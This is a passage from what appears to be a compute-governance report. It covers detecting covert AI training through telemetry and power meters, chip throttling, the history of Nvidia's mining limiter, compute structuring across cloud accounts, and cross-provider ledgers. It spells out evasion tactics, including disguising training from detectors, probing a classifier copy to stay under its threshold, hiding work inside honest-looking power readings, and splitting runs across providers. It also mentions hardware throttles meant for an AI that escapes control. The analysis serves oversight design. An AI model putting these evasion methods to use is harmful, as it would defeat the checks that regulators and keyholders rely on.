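Both calculations assume that errors on different chips are independent, and they probably aren't. A software update, a change in the model or an evening rush of users affects thousands of chips at once. Kimpson's check flagged 0.1 per cent of idle windows on one day and 9 per cent on the next. If a change like the one behind the 29 per cent rate affected the whole fleet, each pod would have about 37 flags, and all 780 pods would raise alarms at once.

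The verifier could raise the requirement to 64 chips, half the pod. Ordinary work would then stay below it even when false alarms were unusually common, but training under the hardest disguise to detect would also stay below it in most half-minute windows. Misses are not independent either, because every chip in a run executes much the same program. A disguise that fools the detector on one chip may well fool it on all the others, and then the vote does not help. Measuring how strongly the errors are linked would require monitoring a large fleet on known work for weeks, which none of the three experiments did.

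### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on a data centre's power supply could replace 100,000 separate detectors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this in a simulated facility where 90 per cent of the AI hardware's peak power went either to one large training run or to inference, and the rest went to small training jobs.

Each step of a training run makes the facility's power rise and fall, about once a second in Kimpson and colleagues' model. This frequency drifts because runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links get congested. Even a slight drift reduced the detection rate of a test for one fixed frequency from 98 to 59 per cent. They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides a five-minute recording into short frames and measures how far each frequency stands out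 in each frame, then finds the strongest continuous path through the frames, subtracting points whenever the path jumps to another frequency. This detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the recordings. The meter needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

At that rate, a facility that did only permitted work would still raise about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues add up the evidence over time. For each five-minute recording they calculate *p*, the share of 5,000 simulated recordings without a large training run that look at least as suspicious. They turn this into a factor and multiply the factors together:

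factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √*p*)

An unremarkable recording has a *p* of about 0.5 and a factor of 0.71, so the product shrinks during ordinary work. A recording more suspicious than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, and two in a row give 1,250. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1 per cent however long the verifier watches, as long as the errors in successive recordings are independent. Simulations of 2,000 days without a large training run produced three false alarms, roughly consistent with the target. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real facility's errors could be linked, for example by a background load that lasts for weeks.

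The researchers simulated eight classes of disguise, and only one seriously weakened detection. A developer could hide training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings by greatly varying the amount of work in each step. Combining evidence across recordings still caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. This disguise does not slow the chips down, but a model of 30 million weights trained this way needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. The extra computation would also bring a trustworthy FLOP counter to the limit sooner. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

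The simulated detector searches for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. If each of Llama 3's 6.2-second steps produced one dip in power, the dips would repeat 0.16 times a second, below that range. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Some permitted work, including scientific programs and large batches of inference, also has a regular cycle and would set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known signals for each facility, though an operator who knew the list could adjust a run to match one of them.

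Equipment that protects the electricity grid could remove the signal altogether. Power stations can't follow swings of tens of megawatts within a second, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, treats the swings between computing and communicating as an engineering problem to solve. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that uses batteries and filters in the rack to spread a sudden 80 per cent drop in power over tens of seconds. With such equipment, a meter outside the building would record almost nothing of the training cycle, even if the operator wasn't trying to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues propose placing a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which must charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, this would take many meters close to the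 chips instead of one at the entrance.

### Training that needs no approval

All the training in the three hardware experiments was far below frontier scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server and trained models of up to 70 billion weights. The other two experiments each used a single H200, with models of up to 21 billion weights in one and 168 million in the other. All of Rahman and Tajdari's runs together took about 117 GPU-hours, which amounts to far less than 10^22 FLOP. A gate set at 10^26 FLOP would have to let all 867 of their training runs proceed, so if it were triggered by detecting training, every correct detection would be a false alarm.

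Ignoring small clusters would exempt the hospital's tumour model, but the detectors would still flag the university group with 1,000 H100s. The gate would need to measure size to let that group through.

Frontier runs might be easier to recognise than the runs in these experiments, because thousands of chips work in step and exchange a lot of data. They might also be harder, because developers write their own low-level software and run many kinds of work in the same building. Nobody has published a test on a multi-server cluster whose developer was trying to hide the training.

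Power draw alone doesn't show the size of a hidden run very well. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared computation could fit within a power reading that looks honest. The energy needed for one operation varies with the type of number, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain at its highest plausible energy cost. If the declared work actually ran at its lowest cost, the difference is available for hidden work:

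hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (highest − lowest cost per declared operation) + spare overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work could use between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, and hidden work as little as 0.8. Ignoring overhead, if the declared work uses only 1.0, an operator could hide half as many operations as it declares (0.4 ÷ 0.8) without raising the reading above the maximum for the declared work alone. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

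Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100s that, in the worst case, a power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip does simpler arithmetic, such as 8-bit integer operations, faster than the declared kind. In a test, they hid work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. Across 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, that share would amount to about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a month.

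If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059. An operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a month on the same chips, and so reach 10^26 in six and a half months.

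## Chips that slow down one kind of work: NVIDIA's mining limiter and later designs

Once a detector has flagged a job as training, the chip itself could slow the job down. In February 2021, Nvidia began selling graphics cards with a limiter of this kind. The cards detected one workload, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and cut its speed by about half.

### How the mining limiter worked

At that time, Ethereum paid "miners" to repeat a fixed calculation called Ethash. A miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of these calculations per second. Ethash relies heavily on memory bandwidth, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). Graphics cards have plenty of bandwidth, so miners bought cards that gamers wanted.

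Nvidia announced the limiter in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Matt Wuebbling, 2021), a week before the first card to include it, the RTX 3060, went on sale. The card's driver, the software that controls it, would look for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia would also sell miners a separate line of cards without display outputs, made from chips that did not meet the GeForce specification, so that mining cards would not reduce the supply for gamers.

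A limit that existed only in the driver would be weak, since an owner can edit or replace a driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes a Twitter reply to such doubts from Bryan Del Rizzo, a public-relations director at Nvidia. He said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented the limiter's removal. In such a handshake, the parts check one another before working together, so altering one of them should not be enough to remove the limit.

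The limiter slowed only mining that used Ethash or similar algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. Nvidia did not apply it to cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. From May 2021, Nvidia added the limiter to newly made cards of several other models.

### How the limit came off

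An early report that the RTX 3060's mining limiter had been cracked was probably mistaken. It gave a speed of 45 million hashes a second for Ethereum, but TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* noted that the figure seemed to come from Octopus, another coin's algorithm, which the limiter did not target.

Nvidia itself caused the limiter's first real failure. In March 2021 it admitted that a driver for software developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit on some RTX 3060 set-ups. The handshake did not prevent this because the driver was a genuine Nvidia driver. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that a later driver, version 466.27, restored the limit. But Nvidia could not recall copies of the faulty driver that people had already downloaded.

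Software then recovered the lost speed in stages, without anyone having to open a chip. By August 2021 one mining program reached about 70 per cent of the full rate on limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research on detecting hidden mining, which predicted that miners might escape notice by holding back and giving up some profit. The partial recovery in 2021 looks like a trade of this kind.

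The limiter held back full-speed mining on most of those cards for about a year. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining altogether, so the delay covered much of the period that mattered. A gate on AI training would have to last longer, because nothing suggests that demand for trained models will end on a known date.

Miners had good reason to keep trying to remove the limit, since doing so roughly doubled what a card could earn. The dedicated mining cards were a poor substitute. In AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the best of them reached 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, while a GeForce RTX 3080 without the limiter reached 98 million on 224 watts. AnandTech thought the mining card would make financial sense only at around $600.

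### Lessons for a gate on training

Nvidia's limiter targeted Ethash, a fixed and public algorithm that every Ethereum miner had to compute exactly because the network rejected any other result. AI training would be harder to recognize because developers can change the model, batch size, number format and timing of the work and still end up with a useful model. Nvidia's limiter lasted little more than a year even with the easier task, so a limiter aimed at training in general would probably be easier to defeat with software alone.

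Throttling also gives the evader quick feedback. Miners could see their hash rate, so they could try a change and know within minutes whether it still triggered the limiter. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's attacks, the evader ran a copy of the classifier alongside the hidden job, training while the copy gave less than a 30 per cent probability of training and switching to other work when the estimate rose. A chip that slows down whenever it detects training gives a cruder version of the same information to anyone who times the job. A detector that reports only to a verifier gives the evader less information.

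AI developers would have a far stronger motive to evade a limiter than cryptocurrency miners did. Halving the speed of 100,000 chips would cost a developer as much as losing 50,000 of them, or $1.25 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. A company could spend a small part of that on engineers working full-time to bypass the limiter.

Nvidia's faulty driver shows that updates are a risk, because whoever can sign one can remove the limit, by accident or on purpose. If a single company signs the firmware of every AI chip, a leader who controls that company can remove the limit on his own chips without asking any keyholder. The keyholders would have to approve updates to the gate as well as training runs. The chip would also have to refuse old firmware, as a flexHEG chip would.

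A false alarm would slow a gamer's graphics card, and Nvidia reduced that risk by choosing a narrow target. Training is a broader target, and errors have a greater effect on large jobs. Suppose that 1,000 chips run a weather simulation in step, that each chip halves its own speed when flagged, and that errors are independent. At the 3.06 per cent error rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, about 31 chips would be slow at any moment. The rest would wait for them, so the whole simulation would run at half speed almost all the time. A job on eight chips would be slowed about 22 per cent of the time. To avoid this, chips would have to decide jointly whether to throttle, for example by a vote across a pod.

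A gate on data-centre chips could be harder to bypass than the mining limiter for other reasons too. Nvidia sold the mining cards to anonymous buyers, no one inspected them, and no regulator punished miners for restoring the speed. One programmer could write a bypass and publish it for everyone. A frontier developer has a known address and would need the bypass to work on a great many chips for weeks without an inspector or employee noticing, and publishing it would alert the regulator. But the developer may have far better engineers than the miners did, and perhaps a government's support.

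### Throttling through the memory system

Manufacturers could also build the limit into the chip's basic design, where no driver could remove it. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, suggest that export rules could specify gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI work. Such a chip would need no detector, so it would raise no false alarms. But like a permanent bandwidth limit, it would also slow approved runs.

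A limit that keyholders can switch on and off would suit a gate better. Rahman and Tajdari propose pairing their classifier with hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications, an idea they attribute to a forthcoming anonymous paper, *Differential Architecture*. The system would classify every workload and automatically slow those that broke the rules.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Wentzlaff and three colleagues at Princeton, describes a throttle of this general kind in detail. The throttle is meant mainly for an AI model that has escaped control and could tamper with any software safeguard, so it is built into the chip's circuits and has no controls that software can reach.

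A GPU's arithmetic units can work only as fast as data reaches them. Between them and the main memory sits the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. Each core also has a small memory of its own, confusingly known as shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. The Princeton team simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted these parts one at a time while it ran the matrix multiplications of language models. At the deepest setting the losses in speed were:

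| Restriction | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache sends replies at an eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory serves an eighth as many requests at once | 63% | 17% |

A chip reuses a lot of data when it reads prompts, so with a small cache it has to keep fetching the same numbers from slower main memory. Writing answers depends mostly on memory, so the chip is idle while it waits for data. An 80 per cent loss of speed makes a job take five times as long. No single restriction slows both kinds of work that much, so a throttle on a whole chatbot service would need at least two.

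Three of the restrictions need only about 5,000 to 11,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and the fourth needs none. The chip can change the setting in one clock cycle, and its speed settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper gives the longest delay as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz take only 57 microseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with a month of training.

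To see how the restrictions affected other work, the team tested them on six non-AI programs, including scientific computing and graphics. All three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than the language models. So did the shared-memory restriction, except on one physics simulation that also depends on that memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Lowering clock speeds was effective against AI but less selective, so the team left it out of the final four.

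These results are promising but narrow, because they come from a simulator and the six programs are Nvidia's samples at their default settings. A weather model working on far more data might need the cache as much as a language model does. The paper also argues that software could not get around the restrictions, because the library it used already adapts its calculations to the hardware. But the team did not try to write better code for a throttled chip, and DeepSeek's engineers found ways to work around the H800's slower links.

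The team tested only inference, which is the main gap for a gate on frontier runs. Like prompt reading, training multiplies large matrices over big batches of tokens, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. But the same restriction would slow a chatbot's prompt-reading chips and the hospital's fine-tuning job. The throttle responds to how a program uses memory, which separates language models from some other software but not a frontier run from permitted AI work. To target frontier runs, it needs a separate detector or an outside order. The paper leaves detection to other work and suggests that a trusted authority could send a cryptographically signed trigger. In a multi-party scheme, the keyholders could jointly act as that authority.

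### Slowing a run or stopping it

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the usual alternative, hardware that halts a training run when it is about to exceed its authorised computation. Slowing the run is milder, but it does not give the keyholders a veto. A developer with 100,000 chips running at 40 per cent of 10^15 FLOP/s could still reach 10^26 FLOP, only later:

| Speed after throttling | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
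|---|---|
| Full | 29 days |
| Half, as with the mining limiter | 58 days |
| One fifth, the deepest cut in the Princeton simulation | 145 days |
| One hundredth, as in RAND's licensing proposal | 7.9 years |

Throttling chips to a hundredth of normal speed effectively halts the work. If they run at a fifth of normal speed, a developer could make up the loss with five times as many chips. A fivefold slowdown amounts to at most 14 months of progress at the recent growth rate of the largest runs, and a leader who expected the keyholders to refuse might well accept that delay.

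Halting also does little harm to training, because developers already restart interrupted runs from saved weights and would lose little besides time. Halting a live service would cut off its users, possibly including a hospital. The case for throttling is therefore stronger for inference, the use the Princeton team had in mind. It is also stronger where the evidence is uncertain, because a false alarm then slows a permitted job instead of stopping it.

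A gate could slow a run first and halt it later. If an alarm went off at 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the level that covers the worst error in the power-draw test, the developer's 100,000 chips would need about 12 days at full speed to reach the limit of 10^26. Cutting them to a fifth of their speed would give the keyholders 59 days to examine the developer's records. A separate, trusted count could then halt the run at the limit if they had not signed. A keyholder who failed to respond would at first delay the run instead of stopping it.

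The slowdown would delay honest developers. A run that was planned to end at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and so never needed approval, would take 30 days to finish its last stretch instead of six unless the keyholders cleared it sooner.

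## Linking small jobs that belong to one large run

A gate can halt or slow a large run only if it detects that the run is large, and a developer can try to avoid detection by splitting the run into smaller jobs. This evasion is called compute structuring, a name taken from banking.

### Structuring at the bank

For decades, American banks have had to add up each customer's cash transactions for the day and report totals over $10,000. A criminal who splits $50,000 into six deposits at different branches on the same day should therefore still trigger a report. Deposits spread over several weeks can stay under the daily limit, so banks also have to report suspicious patterns. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was earned legally. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, because a shop that deposits $9,000 every evening has done nothing wrong.

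Banks can add up deposits only if they know whose money it is, so when a company opens an account, its bank must identify the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control the company. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, to change how often banks must collect this information.

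Ten jobs of 10^25 FLOP make up one run of 10^26 FLOP only if weights or gradients pass between them. Otherwise they may be training ten small models or running ten climate simulations. A provider therefore can't just add up a customer's jobs the way a bank can add ten deposits of $9,000 to get $90,000. To link jobs, it needs to know both who is behind them and what data they exchange.

### What a cloud provider can see

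*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could find structured runs using records they mostly keep already. Providers know which chips a customer reserved and for how long, and they monitor traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, and energy use. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect customers' code or training data, since that would breach confidentiality. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that providers could probably use these records to work out whether a job is large-scale training and how much computation it used, but not what data went into the model.

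Seferis and Fist sort evasion into three classes. In sequential structuring, the developer splits training into pieces and runs them one after another, possibly on different accounts or providers, with each piece starting from the partly trained weights of the one before. This is the easiest class to carry out because only the logistics change. In parallel structuring, several accounts each train a copy of the model at the same time and exchange updates. In masking, the developer makes training look like other work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that the job resembles a chatbot service.

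### A job test and a customer test

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms. One tests each job against limits on its total operations, its rate of operations and the bandwidth between its servers. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three limits, as "potentially training" if it reaches only one or two, and as non-training if it reaches none. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10^24 on total operations, so that a job doing a hundredth of a frontier-scale run would still reach it.

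The other is a customer test, which adds up the compute of all of one customer's potential training jobs that follow one another. It also adds jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer goes forward for inspection if any total reaches 10^26 FLOP, or if any total divided by its duration reaches the rate limit.

The rate limit depends on an assumption about competition. Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend at most 18 months training a model, and usually about 100 days. They don't try to make secret training impossible. They want it to take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the rate is:

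10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^18 FLOP/s

That is about 1,000 H100s at full speed. The job test counts theoretical operations, the most the rented chips could do, so a developer can't lower the figure by making the chips look idle.

### A run in a hundred pieces

Suppose a developer wants 10^26 FLOP and splits the run into a hundred jobs of 10^24 or slightly less. If every chip is an H100 at full speed, the result depends on how the developer schedules the jobs:

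| Jobs | Chips per job | Schedule | Total time | Outcome of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 | one after another | 116 days | the first job exceeds the rate limit |
| 100 of 10^24 FLOP | 900 | one after another | 3.5 years | the total reaches 10^26 with the last job |
| 100 of 10^24 FLOP | 900 | all at once | 13 days | inspection if the jobs exchange enough data |
| 112 of 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 900 | all at once, with slower links | 12 days | every job counts as non-training |

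A developer with 10,000 chips gains nothing by splitting the run into small jobs, because its rate is ten times the limit from the first day. A developer with 900 chips stays under the rate limit, but the run takes longer. Seferis and Fist would count that as a success, though the alarm comes only when the developer submits the last job, with 99 per cent of the computation already done.

The jobs in the last row can escape both tests. Each is below 10^24 FLOP and below 10^18 FLOP/s, and if the links between its servers are also slightly slower than the bandwidth limit, the job test discards it. The customer test then has no jobs to add up. Seferis and Fist do not add rates across jobs. This is correct for jobs run in sequence, but 112 simultaneous jobs of 900 chips each run at a combined 10^20 FLOP/s, as much as a frontier cluster.

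The provider could close the gap by applying the rate limit to all of a customer's chips together, before it sorts the jobs. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* notes that standard billing already lets providers track and control how much computing each customer uses. Their *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million hours on one H100 at full speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $56 million, which the provider would notice in its billing records.

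### Customers with nothing to hide

The hospital's eight chips run at less than a hundredth of the rate limit. Even a year of continuous use would come to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the job would pass. The university group with 1,000 H100s would reach the rate limit on its first day. A weather service with 3,000 chips would run at three times the limit, and a chatbot company with 100,000 chips would run at a hundred times the limit.

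A company that rents 500 chips would never reach the rate limit, but its total would reach 10^26 operations after a little over six years. The customer test would then flag the company even if it had trained fifty unrelated models, because the test adds up sequential jobs without checking whether any job passed weights to the next.

Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed runs. They expect inspections to cost little because only a few companies can finance a frontier model. But their rate limit is one hundredth of the speed of a 100,000-chip cluster, so it would also flag many customers who could never afford such a cluster. Faster chips would push more customers over the limit. Nvidia's B200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so a customer would need only about 400 of them to reach it.

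A provider could rule out some of these customers using only the volume of data that their jobs load and save, which it already measures. A developer continuing a run must load the existing weights at the start of each job and save new ones at the end. For a model the size of Llama 3, that is at least 810 gigabytes each way. The university group's jobs could not be part of such a run if they never saved a file close to that size. A chatbot service loads a large model but has no reason to save an altered copy, although its chat logs might be just as big.

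The remaining customers need a real inspection, and here disguise still helps the cheat. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole defence collapses if a tenant can make training look like other work to its cloud host. Seferis and Fist maintain that masking can only add activity, since fake traffic doesn't reduce the operations that training needs. Seferis and Fist are right about the alarm, because the number of rented chips is the same whatever the chips are doing. But an inspector who has to decide whether 10,000 chips are running a chatbot or a training run disguised as one needs a way to recognise training, and the experiments with telemetry and power draw showed how much a determined developer can weaken those methods.

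### How much data ties two jobs together

For jobs that run at the same time, the evidence of a link is the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist would limit that exchange to the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of weight updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude for safety. Over 54 days of training at 6.2 seconds a step, Llama 3 made about 750,000 updates. At 810 gigabytes each, one copy of the model would have to send about 610 petabytes, so a thousandfold reduction would give a limit of 610 terabytes.

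Copies that averaged their weights only once every 500 steps would each send about 1,200 terabytes, which is still over the limit. If they also compressed the data a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart allow in their estimates, each would send 12 terabytes and fall below the limit. The provider could lower the limit to 10 terabytes, but then it would also link the jobs of any customer who moves large datasets between projects.

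Seferis and Fist think only training with near-zero communication would defeat their method. They doubt that such training will work at the frontier soon, because the experiments they cite used four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion weights. They also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which a provider could recognise, and they would treat any job that resembles training and sends data outside as suspicious. If a developer uses many small private sites instead of a cloud, there is no provider to measure the exchange.

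### Ten accounts at ten providers

The customer test adds up jobs only if they carry the same customer's name. To make this work across cloud providers, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that each checks its customers' identities, and that all report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.

The count of providers is misleading because a developer can split a structured run among providers that could not host all of it. A developer that spends a year on a run of 10^26 FLOP, at 40 per cent of peak speed, needs about 7,900 H100s. Split evenly among ten providers, that is under 800 chips each, which is below the rate limit at every provider. Many companies can rent out 800 chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and a $1.2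 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese provider. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting jobs split across accounts and providers among its open research questions.

Identity checks have a similar weakness. Providers already record names, billing addresses, payment cards and IP addresses, but these identify whoever opened the account, so a developer could set up ten companies with ten sets of records. To link them, the provider would have to find each company's beneficial owner, as a bank does, and check again when ownership changed.

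Ansari cites a game-theoretic analysis by RAND, which finds that identity checks do not depend on compute thresholds. They depend on information that reveals who the user is and what the user intends. A simple game shows why that matters. Suppose an unapproved model is worth $1 billion to a developer, who would lose the model and pay a fine if caught. Cheating pays as long as

chance of being caught < value of the model ÷ (value of the model + fine)

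To deter the developer, the regulator has to catch at least half of all cheats if the fine is $1 billion, and 91 per cent if it is $100 million. But if the regulator inspects only customers above a FLOP threshold, a developer who keeps every account below it has no chance of being caught, and no fine is large enough to deter. Identity checks or random inspections of smaller customers would create a chance of catching the developer, so a fine could deter again.

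The largest gap involves developers that own their chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the big cloud companies. They would apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customers. The law can require this, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Seferis and Fist's method needs an independent provider whose interests differ from the developer's. Without one, an authorization gate has to rely on protected meters or on-site inspectors.

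Seferis and Fist base their argument on these assumptions and did not test either algorithm on real records. Their "likely feasible" conclusion is most convincing when a single developer rents from a few cooperative providers under its own name.

### What American providers have to report

The United States came close to collecting some of the necessary records. The 2023 executive order called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. It also called for operators to report clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s, with links above 100 gigabits a second. The Commerce Department had proposed customer identification rules by early 2024 (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

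In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* found that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify who their customers were or to share that information with the government. Providers probably know a lot about their largest customers, but they don't have to tell anyone when a customer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP.

Congress and the Commerce Department have since concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are barred from buying. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export law did not cover cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)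 reported. The Senate's version covers customers who rent bare hardware to train a model but not those who train on a managed platform. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends closing this gap.

BIS went ahead with its own rule, in force since 19 November 2026. It said the rule should stop companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

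The rule is the closest thing now in force to an anti-structuring rule. It defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is close to the rate limit implied by Seferis and Fist's method. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a little over four years. The INF Tech arrangement would be about three times the threshold even if its chips were no faster than H100s.

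BIS also adds up the computing capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and data as one system. It looks to the ultimate parent, which makes it harder for a Chinese group to hide behind subsidiaries. But as Morrison Foerster describes the calculation, two unrelated providers that each sold 700 H100s to the same customer would both stay under the threshold. The rule counts capacity whether or not customers use it for training, and it does not cover customers from most countries.

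### Who keeps the combined ledger

A gate that acts on a customer's total across providers needs a single ledger, and whoever keeps it must be able to tell when two entries belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers. Every provider would have to use the same identifier for the same customer, so somebody would still hold the list that matches identifiers to names.

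Before starting a large job, the provider would have to check the customer's total in the ledger and reserve the FLOP that the job could use, much as a card authorization reserves funds. If the reservation would take the total past 10^26, the job would wait for the keyholders' signatures. If jobs were recorded only after they finished, a customer with a total of 8.5 × 10^25 could ask ten providers at the same moment for 10^25 each. Every provider would see room for its own job, and the customer would end up with 1.85 × 10^26.

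If a single government kept the ledger, it could leave out its own runs, or a favoured developer's, and the other keyholders would not know there was anything to approve. An association of cloud providers would have a similar but milder conflict of interest, since several providers develop frontier models or have close ties to companies that do. Seferis and Fist suggest an international regulator, which would need the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate. They think providers might start sharing records voluntarily before then.

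Alternatively, each provider could send the same signed entry to every keyholder and start a large job only after enough of them confirmed that the total was under the limit. With five keyholders and three confirmations required, hiding a run would take three dishonest keyholders, the same number needed to approve one. However, every keyholder would learn how much computing each developer buys.

In the United States, the ledger's contents also affect whether it is lawful. The law journal article *Compute Monitoring* discusses limits under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A provider that monitors customers' data with no purpose of its own may count as an agent of the government. Usage totals probably have weaker protection than encrypted content, because customers already share them with the provider. A ledger of chip-hours is therefore less likely to be unlawful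 than one that requires providers to look inside jobs.

The keyholders would also have to check for jobs that a provider left out. They could compare its entries with the number of chips it owns. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and its entries account for only 60,000, the provider has to show what the other 40,000 were doing.

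## Training spread over many small sites

Comparing a provider's entries with its chips works only at data centres that the keyholders know about. A developer could put its own chips in many sites, each too small for any rule to cover, and train one model across them over ordinary internet connections.

### How separate sites can train one model

Conventional training would be far too slow on such connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model the size of DeepSeek V3, trained by sites each with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Exchanging full gradients would take about eight days per weight update, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed would take about 5,000 years.

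Low-communication training gets round this by making the exchanges rare. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference sums up all the changes it made during the round.
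4. The sites average these differences and apply the result to the starting weights, so that they all hold the same model again.

DiLoCo, the method Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran on two servers, adds momentum to the last step, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, notes that this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

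The sites can also shrink what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each site therefore sent 14 bits for every 64 values instead of 2,048, which made the updates 146 times smaller. Each site added most of what it had left out to its next update, so little was lost.

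If sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps and compressed them 146-fold, data transfer would take about 25 days instead of 5,000 years. Nobody has combined the two methods at that scale.

Large developers have legitimate reasons to want methods for training across many sites. In conventional training, one broken chip can stall all the others. The Google team simulated failures in a run on 2.4 million chips and found that a single synchronised group did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 groups that trained separately and merged their updates. Developers also struggle to get enough electricity in one place.

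### Distributed and decentralised training

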